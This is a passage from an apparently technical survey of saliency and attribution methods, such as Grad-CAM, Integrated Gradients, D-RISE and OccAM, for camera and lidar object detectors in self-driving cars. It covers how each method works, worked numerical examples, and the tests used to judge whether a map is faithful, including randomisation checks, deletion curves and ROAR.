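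The backward pass stops at the last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM takes about as little computation as a plain gradient. Its maps are coarse, however. The networks in the original experiments had final feature maps of 14 × 14 cells. On an image 1,600 pixels wide, each cell would be about 114 pixels across, wider than many distant pedestrians. Detectors often keep finer grids, but a Grad-CAM map still cannot separate a cyclist's hand from the handlebar at 60 m. Grad-CAM also sets negative totals to zero, which removes evidence against the class, such as a signpost that makes a bicycle harder to recognise.

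VisualBackProp, an early method for driving, used feature maps without any gradients. Bojarski and colleagues developed it during NVIDIA's work on a network that steered a car directly from camera images. Zablocki (2025), in slides on explaining self-driving cars, lists their 2017 work among the methods that show where a model looks. VisualBackProp averages the feature maps in each layer, enlarges the average from the deepest layer, multiplies it by the average from the layer before, and repeats this until it reaches the image. It needs only one forward pass. But the calculation leaves out the final layers, which turn the feature maps into a steering angle, so the VisualBackProp map would stay the same if an engineer changed those layers to make the car steer left instead of right.

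### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues addressed the problem of the flat reflector curve by computing gradients at many points instead of one. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, usually all black, and brightens it gradually until it becomes the real image x. It adds up each pixel's gradients along the way and multiplies the result by the pixel's total change:

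$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. For the reflector, the brightness goes from 0 to 2, and the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full change in confidence.

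The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, which corresponds to the efficiency axiom for Shapley values. In practice, developers approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), and they advise checking the total and adding steps if it is off.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. Suppose a detector's confidence equals the strength of the weaker of two cues. The visible wheel has strength 1, the rider's outline has strength 3, and the baseline sets both to zero. The wheel is always the weaker cue along the straight path from the baseline to the input, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole score of 1 and gives the outline nothing. The Shapley value is 0.5 for each, since whichever cue is added second produces the entire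 increase. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function, say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

They also prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method that follows a single path from baseline to input and always treats interchangeable features equally. This proof is weaker support for the method than it seems. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. They also don't determine which baseline to use.

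### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid gradients altogether. Their method hides random parts of an image many times and compares the outputs:

1. Draw a small grid of random ones and zeros, such as 16 × 16 cells, where each cell is 1 with probability p.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, smoothing the edges between cells, and crop it at a random offset.
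3. Multiply the image by this mask, which turns the hidden parts black, and run the network.
4. Repeat with N masks, then average the masks, giving each one a weight equal to the network's score for that masked image.

For a pixel λ, the result is

$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

where I is the image, M_i a mask and f the score. This is approximately the average score over the runs in which the pixel was visible.

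Suppose the cyclist score is 0.9 whenever the front wheel is visible and 0.1 whenever it is hidden, nothing else matters, and p = 0.5. The wheel then gets a value of 0.9 on the map. A patch of sky gets 0.5, even though it is irrelevant, because the wheel is visible in about half the runs that show the sky. Only the differences between regions are informative, so a moderate value does not mean that the network used a region.

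The values are also noisy. With 1,000 masks, each region is visible in about 500 runs, and the value for the sky has a standard error of about 0.018. Halving that error requires four times as many masks. A cue that changes the score by only 0.02 would be hard to detect with either number of masks. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) lists as an advantage of soft masks that they give smooth maps, which agree better with human explanations. But the smoothness comes from the masks, so a network that relied on scattered single pixels would get a smooth map too.

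### Attention weights

Detectors such as DETR use transformers, which are networks that contain attention layers. For each position it computes, an attention layer gives each part of the image a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the numbers that represent those parts. An engineer can record the weights during one forward pass and draw them over the image without running the network again.

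A large attention weight does not guarantee a large contribution. Suppose a layer gives a van a weight of 0.7 and a cyclist a weight of 0.3, but the numbers it averages are 0.1 for the van and 2 for the cyclist. The van contributes 0.07 and the cyclist 0.6, so the map highlights the object that contributes less. If earlier layers have mixed information from the two regions, the weight on the van's position also covers some information about the cyclist. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a related objection for language networks with a memory. An input can reach the output through the memory as well as through attention, so a map of the attention alone leaves out the other routes.

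The methods differ widely in the access they need and the work they take:

| Method | Access | Passes for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation | All layers | One forward, one backward |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer and those after it | One forward, part of one backward |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients at the input | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward |
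| Attention weights | Attention layers | One forward |
| RISE | Inputs and outputs only | Often thousands forward |

If a forward pass takes 25 milliseconds, running the network on 1,000 masked versions of a single frame takes 25 seconds. A camera that takes ten images a second records another 250 in that time. Integrated Gradients can take about as long. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, 300 steps take 22.5 seconds. Both methods are fast enough for an engineer studying a recorded drive, but too slow for a safety driver to use on the road.

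### A pedestrian in a black coat

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore gets a score of zero, no matter how the network uses it.

Consider a pedestrian in a black coat in front of a pale wall. Suppose a detector recognises the pedestrian by contrast, so that its score is w − c, where w is the brightness of the wall and c that of the coat, on a scale from 0 to 1. With w = 0.8 and c = 0, the score is 0.8. Three uniform baselines give three different explanations:

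| Baseline | Score for the coat | Score for the wall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| White (1) | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The detector's score is zero on all three baselines and the attributions add up correctly in every row, so the check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend does not reveal the problem. They also advise choosing a baseline with a near-zero output and no visible signal, and black meets both conditions. An engineer who used a black baseline would conclude that the detector relied only on the wall. If the coat were very dark grey (c = 0.05), its attribution would be −0.05, as if the coat had made the pedestrian slightly harder to detect.

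RISE has the same weakness because it hides pixels by turning them black. Hiding a black coat changes nothing, so any importance RISE assigns to the coat comes from brighter pixels that the same patches of the mask reveal. The plain gradient, however, is nonzero on the coat in this example, because brightening the coat slightly would lower the score.

Averaging over black and white baselines gives the coat 0.5 and the wall 0.3, which at least shows that both matter. Sundararajan and colleagues mention random noise as another baseline. A more direct test is to edit the image so that the coat is as pale as the wall. The score then drops to zero, which shows that the detector relies on the contrast and would have trouble detecting a pale coat on the same street.

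### From a class score to a box

An image classifier returns one score per class, but a detector also locates each object. Each box has a class score and four coordinates, one for each edge, and each of these five numbers has its own gradient map. For example, the wheels may determine the class "cyclist" while the rider's outstretched arm determines the right edge. *DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, computes gradient maps for both the class and the box, and its evaluation favoured SmoothGrad combined with guided backpropagation.

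A scene with 30 objects needs 150 gradient maps, one for each of the five numbers per object. Each map explains only one of the many candidate boxes that the detector produces. The detector discards low-confidence candidates and keeps the highest-scoring box among those that overlap. The gradient of that box's score does not explain why the detector kept that box over the others.

Masking runs into another difficulty. Hiding part of a cyclist may move the box, change its label to "pedestrian", split it in two or remove it altogether, so an engineer has to decide which new box, if any, corresponds to the original. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) points out that LIME and RISE can be adapted to detectors but mainly explain the class and leave out the location. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*,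 solve both problems with D-RISE, which uses the same masks but replaces the class score with a measure of similarity between boxes. The similarity is the product of three numbers:

- **Overlap:** the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. A box 40 pixels wide that moves 10 pixels sideways has an overlap of 0.6 with its old position.
- **Class similarity:** how closely the class probabilities of the two boxes agree, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of probabilities.
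- **Objectness:** the detector's estimate that the new box contains any object at all. D-RISE leaves this out for detectors that do not produce such an estimate.

Suppose a masked image yields a box with an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7. Its similarity to the original is the product of these, 0.504. Another box, on a neighbouring cyclist, has a perfect class similarity and an objectness of 0.95, but an overlap of only 0.1, so it scores 0.095. D-RISE weights the mask by the highest score, 0.504, and then averages the masks as RISE does.

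Petsiuk and colleagues ran D-RISE with 5,000 masks, which took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. The same runs can be used to explain every object detected in the image, so D-RISE compares better with gradient methods on crowded street scenes than those times suggest.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. With YOLOv3, the most salient pixel lay inside the object's labelled box in 97% of cases for D-RISE, 73% for plain gradients and 52% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did badly partly because its map for one person highlighted all the people in the picture. These percentages measure plausibility. When the researchers deleted the most salient pixels first and measured how quickly the detection deteriorated, D-RISE and plain gradients scored almost the same, at 0.044 and 0.046 (lower is better).

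The better evidence for D-RISE comes from a test with a deliberately planted fault. A detector was trained on images in which a coloured dot had been added at the corner of every fire hydrant's box. When the dot was moved elsewhere, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was only background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. On unaltered test images, the detector's precision for hydrants fell by 11%, which shows it had come to depend on the dot.

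D-RISE multiplies overlap and class similarity into a single score, so its map does not show which one changed. If hiding the rider's arm lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5, the box may have moved or the class may have changed. An engineer must look at the two values separately to find out.

### Removing lidar points

A lidar detector takes a list of points, each with a position and a measure of how strongly the surface reflected the laser. An engineer can leave a point off the list without choosing a colour to replace it, which hiding a camera pixel would require. But removing points one at a time would mean running the detector too many times, and would rarely hide a whole part of an object, such as the side of a car.

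Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022), in *OccAM's Laser*, divide space into cubes with 20 cm edges and keep or remove all the points in a cube together. They randomly rotate and shift the grid of cubes in each run so that individual points can still get different scores. OccAM scores each point by averaging, over the runs that kept it, the similarity between the original box and its best match in each run.

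Laser beams spread out with distance, so a car 10 m away occupies about four times as many cubes as one 50 m away. If every cube had the same chance of removal, the detector would still find the near car almost every time and hardly ever find the distant one, and neither result would help to rank the points. OccAM therefore keeps a larger share of the cubes at greater distances (only 15% at 25 m).

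Its similarity measure is also stricter than D-RISE's. A new box counts only if it has the same class as the original and overlaps it. The box's score is the detector's confidence multiplied by separate terms for position, size and orientation. For example, if the confidence is 0.8, the centre has moved by 0.3 m (a term of 0.7), the size term is 0.9 and the angle is off by 0.1 radians (a term of 0.9), the similarity is about 0.45. Schinagl and colleagues can also use each term alone to draw a separate map. For cars, the roof mattered most for the estimated orientation, and the front pillars beside the windscreen mattered most for the estimated size.

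The analysis took about 50 seconds per scene, with 3,000 runs, for PointPillars, a fast lidar detector, on recorded drives from the KITTI benchmark. A rough map took 300 runs and six seconds. PointPillars relied heavily on number plates, which reflect the laser strongly. When Schinagl and colleagues retrained it without the reflection values, it relied more on the edges of cars. For pedestrians, the outline of the head and shoulders mattered most in all the detectors they compared. The maps also suggested that PointPillars had mistaken a trailer for a car because of its number plate, and a rubbish container for a car because its upper rear edge resembled a roof rail.

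More surprisingly, the detector sometimes still found a car after Schinagl and colleagues removed every point inside its box. The maps showed that it was using the gap the car had left in the points on the ground. Like the black coat, this gap is a feature that consists of missing signal. OccAM could detect it only through the surrounding ground points, so a score that ignored everything outside the box would have missed it.

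OccAM's results also show how much a plausibility score depends on the labels. The highest-scoring point lay inside the labelled box for 90% of correctly detected objects. When Schinagl and colleagues enlarged the boxes by 10%, the figure rose to 97%, because KITTI's boxes leave out the side mirrors.

### Objects the detector missed

The most dangerous error in a scene may be a missed object, such as a pedestrian with no predicted box. Gradient methods cannot explain the miss because they need an output to start from. D-RISE can start from any box, including one that a person draws around the pedestrian afterwards. But someone must first notice the miss in a recording, so neither method can explain it while the car is driving.

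Petsiuk and colleagues made a saliency map for a backpack that the detector had missed. The map still highlighted the straps, which suggests that the detector had responded to them but discarded the detection at a later stage, perhaps when it removed overlapping boxes. They suggest that if a map highlights nothing, the detector never learned the relevant features.

An empty map can have other causes. If no masked image yields a box resembling the target, every mask gets a weight near zero and the map is blank. OccAM's rule on class and overlap makes this more likely because it gives no weight to a faint box with the wrong label. The masks may have hidden too much, or the object may have been barely visible to begin with. When an object near the sensor has only a few points, for example because something else blocks most of it, Schinagl and colleagues recommend adjusting the share of points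 kept.

The map can also give its lowest value to the cause of a failure, where few people would look for it. Suppose glare on the lens prevents a detector from finding a pedestrian, and masks that hide the glare restore the box with a similarity of 0.6. If masks hide the glare half the time and nothing else affects the detection, the glare gets a value of 0 and everything else gets about 0.3.

### Comparisons of the methods

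In *Explaining Bounding Boxes in Deep Object Detectors Using Post Hoc Methods*, Nogueira, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared gradient methods with D-RISE on driving images from KITTI. As a check, they also used Pascal VOC, a general collection of photographs with fewer and larger objects. They trained versions of Faster R-CNN with 50 and 101 convolutional layers on each dataset. They also trained one version only to place boxes, not to classify their contents, and a YOLO detector on KITTI.

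One study tried to explain the location of a bounding box rather than its class. Gradient methods need a single number to explain, so the study used the length of the box's diagonal and, separately, the diagonal's slope. It then applied Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad with 25 noisy copies of each image. Both numbers stay the same if the whole box moves sideways, so these maps can explain a box's size and shape but not its position in the image. Position may matter more for a car that must judge whether a pedestrian is in its lane or on the pavement.

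Nogueira and colleagues found that D-RISE and guided backpropagation gave the most concentrated maps, and that D-RISE highlighted regions that made more sense to people. They relied mainly on visual inspection, so the result concerns plausibility more than faithfulness. The simple Grad-CAM maps were often vague, so they tried contrastive versions that compare the predicted box with a shifted or resized copy. The copy provides an explicit alternative for the explanation to address, as in "why does the box end here rather than half a metre further left?"

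A more recent comparison shows how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge, though it used everyday photographs rather than driving images. Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025), in *ODExAI*, tested D-RISE, D-CLOSE and G-CAME. D-CLOSE also masks the image but divides it into segments at several scales. G-CAME is a relative of Grad-CAM that concentrates the map around the object with a bell-shaped weighting. These are the results for Faster R-CNN on COCO, with 2,000 masks for the two masking methods:

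| Method | Most salient pixel inside the labelled box | Faithfulness score (higher is better) | Time per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-CLOSE | 88% | 0.863 | 71 s |
| D-RISE | 84% | 0.715 | 99 s |
| G-CAME | 96% | 0.549 | 0.5 s |

The faithfulness score measures how much the detection changes when the highest-scoring pixels are added or removed first. G-CAME ranked first on location and last on faithfulness for both detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested, on both COCO and Pascal VOC. It does well on location partly because its weighting is centred on the object, which pulls the highest scores into the box. The same weighting would lower the scores of a parked van or a gap in the ground points, even if the detector depended on it. The faithfulness score is also biased, towards D-CLOSE and D-RISE, because computing it involves altering images much as those methods do to make their maps.

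## Testing whether a saliency map reflects the network

A saliency map can closely match an object's location, as G-CAME's maps do, and still score poorly on faithfulness. Engineers therefore need tests that do not depend on what a person thinks the map should highlight. Some tests scramble the network and check whether the map changes. Others delete parts of the input and check whether the output changes as the map predicts.

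### Scrambling the network

What a network has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that multiply the signals passing between its layers. If an engineer replaces the weights with random numbers, the network can no longer tell a cyclist from a bush, so a map that explained the trained network should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

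1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

One of their similarity measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it both with and without the signs of the scores.

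In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of a training set and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, such a network does no better than guessing. If its saliency maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the method cannot be explaining how images relate to labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test because its maps stayed almost the same even when every layer had random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed the weight test.

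As the weights became random, the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores soon lost any relation to the original signs, but the maps still looked much like the originals. The maps stayed similar because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Suppose a cyclist's jacket has a brightness of 0.9, the road has 0.1, and the baseline is black. If the gradients are random numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average size of a score is 0.45 on the jacket and 0.05 on the road. A heat map that ignores the signs then highlights the jacket even though the network is untrained.

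Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, an untrained filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, and found the two strikingly alike. They explained the resemblance for a network with a single convolutional layer. In a uniform part of the image, all the layer's units switch on or off together, so the gradient is the same throughout that part. At an edge, neighbouring units differ, so the gradient changes, whatever the weights are. Since the outline of a cyclist consists of edges, a safety engineer could easily mistake such a map for evidence that the network had recognised a cyclist.

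Failing the test is a good reason not to use a method for debugging, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method explains the network. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random pattern would pass easily, because its picture would change every time the weights did, yet the picture would explain nothing.

### How the images affect the result

A method can also fail the sanity check because of the test images, even if its maps depend on the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that many of the original test images showed one object on its own, such as a handwritten digit on a blank background. A random network has nothing else to respond to, so its map shows the digit. The correct map for the trained network also shows the digit, so the two maps match.

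Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses, so a test on one kind of task cannot isolate the effect of the weights. They built tasks in which the correct map was known and differed from what a random network would produce. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They trained a network to about 77% accuracy on these pairs. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one.

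The earlier result still holds. Guided backpropagation gave nearly unchanged maps for random networks on ordinary photographs, and Yona and Greenfeld's evidence against such tests consists mainly of example maps. But their result means that failing on single-object pictures is not enough to rule out a method for all images. Street scenes are closer to the espresso and the baboon, because a map for a cyclist could highlight the cyclist, a van or a road sign, which gives a trained and a random network more room to differ.

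Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful method must depend on the model, but they argue that with well-chosen images the test becomes too easy to help anyone choose between methods. They suggest comparing methods on tasks with a known answer instead, as Petsiuk and colleagues did by adding coloured dots beside fire hydrants.

### Randomisation tests on detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended the weight test from classifiers to the detectors Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0. They used guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, to make maps for both the class and the edges of the bounding box. The test used 15 COCO images.

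They judged the maps by eye. The map from the fully randomised detector gained one point for each of these properties and lost one point for each that was missing:

- It does not look like the output of an edge detector.
- It does not highlight only the detected object.
- It highlights more than one object.
- Its texture differs from that of the original map.
- It has no artefacts such as checkerboard patterns.
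- Its range of values differs from that of the original map.

A combination of detector and method got one extra point if it had at least one of these properties, so the maximum was 7.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the detector matters more than the explanation method, but the scores only partly support this. For Faster R-CNN, scores differed by four points between methods, while scores for Integrated Gradients differed by only two points across all three detectors. EfficientDet-D0 also contains none of the units that guided backpropagation treats specially, so on that detector the method acts like a plain gradient, which had already passed the test on classifiers. The score of 7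 on EfficientDet-D0 is therefore little evidence of how guided backpropagation itself performs.

The scoring was subjective, the sample was tiny, and none of the images came from a driving dataset. It is also unclear which methods passed. A method passes if it earns the extra point, so it could pass with only one of the six properties. The text therefore lists all the methods as passing, but the captions list Faster R-CNN as failing. A numerical measure of visual similarity did not resolve this, because Faster R-CNN's maps contained a checkerboard pattern that remained after the randomisation and kept the similarity high.

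For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained an SSD detector on sonar images of marine debris with random class labels and noisy box coordinates. No method failed, although for some classes the maps differed only in intensity and texture. They did not run this test on EfficientDet-D0, so their experiments do not fully support their statement that it alone passes both tests.

The practice of testing each pair of detector and method does carry over to driving. If Integrated Gradients passes on one detector, that is weak evidence that it will pass on another. The weight test requires no training, so an engineer can run it on the car's own detector, with street scenes, in an afternoon.

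### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test leaves the network unchanged and removes parts of the image in order of their scores, highest first. If the scores are accurate, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so the output should rise quickly. Researchers plot the output against the share of the image removed or restored, and summarise each curve by the area under it. A smaller area is better for deletion, and a larger area is better for insertion.

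Suppose an image consists of five equal regions: a bicycle, its rider, a van, the road and the sky. The score for "cyclist" is 0.9 if the bicycle and rider are both visible, 0.5 for the bicycle alone, 0.4 for the rider alone and 0 if neither is visible. Map A ranks the bicycle first and the rider second. Map B ranks the van first, then the bicycle, then the rider.

| Regions removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
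|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Insertion, map A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Insertion, map B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

Map A does better on both tests, as it should, because the van has no effect on this score. Some researchers delete the regions the map ranks lowest first instead of running an insertion test. If the deleted regions look the same as the empty image, this produces the insertion test's images in reverse order, so the area is the same.

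For a detector, the curve must account for both the box and the confidence. The deletion score in *Explaining What Machines See* multiplies the overlap between the new box and the original by the new confidence, then divides by the original confidence. If hiding the front wheel reduces the overlap to 0.8 and halves the confidence, the score falls from 1 to 0.4.

### Attention maps from a camera-lidar detector

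Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, applied deletion tests to CMT, a transformer detector that combines a lidar with six cameras. CMT divides the lidar's top-down view into 180 × 180 cells and each camera's view into 40 × 100 cells, then turns each cell into a token, a list of numbers that describes the cell. This produces 32,400 lidar tokens and 24,000 camera tokens across the six cameras.

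CMT also has a set of queries, each of which can become one detected object. Every query gathers information from the tokens through six attention layers, and each layer has eight heads, which are separate sets of attention weights computed in parallel. Beemelmanns and colleagues turned these weights into a map as follows:

1. Record the weight that each query gives each token in every layer and head.
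2. Keep the highest-scoring queries and discard any whose confidence is below a threshold.
3. Average the weights over all layers and heads.
4. For each token, take the highest weight that any remaining query gives it.
5. Separate the lidar tokens from the camera tokens and stretch each part back to the size of the original view.

If $A^{(\ell)}_{h,q,s}$ is the weight that query q gives token s in layer ℓ and head h, with L layers and H heads, the value of the map at token s is

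$$m_s=\max_q\ \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(\ell)}_{h,q,s}$$

The test used drives from nuScenes. Beemelmanns and colleagues deleted all lidar points in the selected grid cells and replaced the selected camera pixels with the average colour of the image. They then measured the detector's performance with the nuScenes Detection Score, which summarizes accuracy over a set of scenes. They tried averaging over the layers, taking the highest weight across layers, and using only the last layer.

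| Map | Area when highlighted regions go first (lower is better) | Area when unhighlighted regions go first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, averaged over layers | 12.2 | 65.7 |
| Attention, highest across layers | 12.9 | 65.5 |
| Attention, last layer only | 11.2 | 64.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Random masking | 52.2 | 52.5 |

The detector's score on undamaged data was 0.729, so an area of about 73 would mean that deletion had no effect. Deletion that started with the regions receiving the least attention came fairly close to that. The three attention maps differed by about one point on each test. The last layer did best on one test and the average on the other, and Beemelmanns and colleagues consider the average the best overall trade-off.

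The results show that the maps distinguish regions the detector needs from regions it doesn't, but not why it detected any particular object. Step 4 merges the attention of all the queries into a single map, and the detection score covers all the objects in the scenes. Any map that covered the objects would probably do well on both tests. An engineer could make one by colouring in the human-labelled boxes, without running the network. Deleting the coloured regions would remove every car and cyclist, so accuracy would fall sharply, and deleting the rest first would leave most objects intact. Random masking is too weak a control to rule this out, because it spreads the deletions across road, sky and buildings as well as objects.

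Suppose this detector recognised cyclists only when a van was nearby. The merged map would show both the van and the cyclist, since each is a detected object, and deleting them would remove both detections. The map would score well on the test, but the test would not show that the cyclist's detection depended on the van.

A stricter test would use the attention of a single query. An engineer would delete the tokens that this query weighted most heavily and check whether its detection deteriorated more than those of neighbouring queries. Deleting random parts of the same object for comparison would show whether the map identifies the parts that matter to the detection or only locates the object.

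Beemelmanns and colleagues also add up the attention on the lidar and on each camera, and display each sensor's share as its contribution. The deletion tests do not check these percentages. A camera that receives 30% of the attention need not supply 30% of the evidence. Switching off that camera and comparing the detections would measure its contribution more directly.

The main advantage of attention maps is that they are quick to compute. Beemelmanns and colleagues left D-RISE out of the comparison because its thousands of masked runs would have taken too long with seven sensors. In a research car, their detector took 24.4 milliseconds per scan on average, and a dashboard screen displayed the attention map live. The version in the car used only lidar and a smaller grid, with further training on the group's own recordings. The faithfulness scores come from tests of the camera-lidar version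 on nuScenes, so they do not directly apply to the maps on the dashboard.

### Testing one pedestrian at a time

Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, ran deletion tests on 300 detected pedestrians from each of two datasets recorded from moving cars, PIE and JAAD. The detector was a YOLOv8s network trained on COCO. Each test used a crop about three times the width and height of the pedestrian's box, and tracked the overlap multiplied by the confidence as pixels turned black.

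D-RISE had an average deletion area of 0.112, compared with 0.350 for EigenCAM, a fast method that shows the dominant pattern in one layer's activity and is not specific to any object or class. This is better evidence about individual detections than a merged map provides, but the earlier objection still applies on a smaller scale. The pedestrian's box fills only about a ninth of the crop, and EigenCAM spread its scores over the surroundings, so a map that simply covered the pedestrian might have beaten EigenCAM too. The test also favours masking methods such as D-RISE, as did Nguyen and colleagues' comparison.

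Florez-Zela's more general finding is that the deletion area tends to rise with the detection's starting score. On PIE, the average area was 0.083 for the least confident third of detections and 0.200 for the most confident third. A curve that starts low has less area under it however good the map is, so this difference doesn't show that D-RISE explains weak detections more faithfully. If a score falls in a straight line to zero, the area is 0.15 for a detection that starts at 0.3 and 0.40 for one that starts at 0.8. Across both datasets, the correlation between the starting score and the area was 0.76. Dividing the average areas on PIE by the average starting scores removes most of the difference, giving about 0.25 for the least confident third and 0.27 for the most confident.

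A gap between the datasets remains even among detections of similar strength. For detections of medium strength, the areas were 0.034 to 0.048 larger on PIE than on JAAD, with the same detector and explanation method. Florez-Zela concludes that engineers should check explanations separately for each environment where a car operates. The absolute areas are harder to reuse, because the test removed up to half of each crop according to the text but 30% according to the table of settings.

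### Unfamiliar images and conflicting scores

A deletion test assumes that the output falls because information is missing, but it may also fall because a street scene covered in grey or black patches is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained classifier fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

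They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Accuracy still fell quickly when they deleted features in that order, so an ordinary deletion test would have made a completely wrong ranking look good.

The colour used to replace deleted pixels can change which saliency method scores best. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs. The gradient multiplied by the input scored best when they replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, but a version of SHAP scored best when they used random colours. One reason is that giving all the pixels along an edge the same colour changes the contrast but leaves a visible line.

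Deleting the lowest-scoring pixels first reversed the ranking. The edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, was among the best because it gives low scores to large plain areas, and removing them barely affects the classifier. This weakens the evidence in the second column of the camera-lidar results, which also came from deleting the lowest-scoring regions first. An edge map of the same street scenes would have been a useful control.

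Tomsett and colleagues also scored maps by removing one pixel at a time and correlating the change in output with the pixel's value on the map. Across images, this score's correlation with the ordinary deletion score was between 0 and 0.34, depending on the saliency method, far lower than it should be if both scores measured faithfulness well. The ranking of the methods also changed from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means chance, the highest agreement was 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. An average over thousands of images is therefore little evidence of whether the map for one braking event is faithful. The study covers a single classifier, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

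*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) found a similar dependence in a much newer kind of network, the transformer, by deleting regions of breast MRI scans in four ways. Changing the deletion method only made the two best saliency methods swap places, with overlapping margins of error, but it had a large effect on how the maps compared with random deletion. With black patches, the method HiResCAM had a deletion area of 0.358 (lower is better), slightly worse than the 0.355 for random deletion. With attention masking, which excludes regions from the transformer's calculation instead of recolouring them, the same maps scored 0.417, clearly better than the 0.512 for random deletion.

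Attention masking avoids having to choose a colour, but it does not transfer perfectly to a detector like CMT, where an earlier network processes the camera images before the attention layers receive them. A token next to a cyclist may contain some information about the cyclist, so excluding the cyclist's own tokens might not remove all of that information.

### Retraining and realistic infilling

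Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve the problem of unfamiliar images by retraining. Their test, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

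The new network was trained on images with grey patches, so the patches themselves no longer cause errors. If its accuracy is still much lower, the deleted pixels contained information that the rest of the image could not replace. With the worst ranking of features in the artificial dataset, accuracy under ROAR stayed level until the deletions reached the four informative features.

On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually did worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help either. Two variants of it did much better than chance, one that squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them and one that uses their variance. Plain gradients had passed the randomisation tests, so a method can depend on the network's weights and still fail to find the pixels that carry the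 most information.

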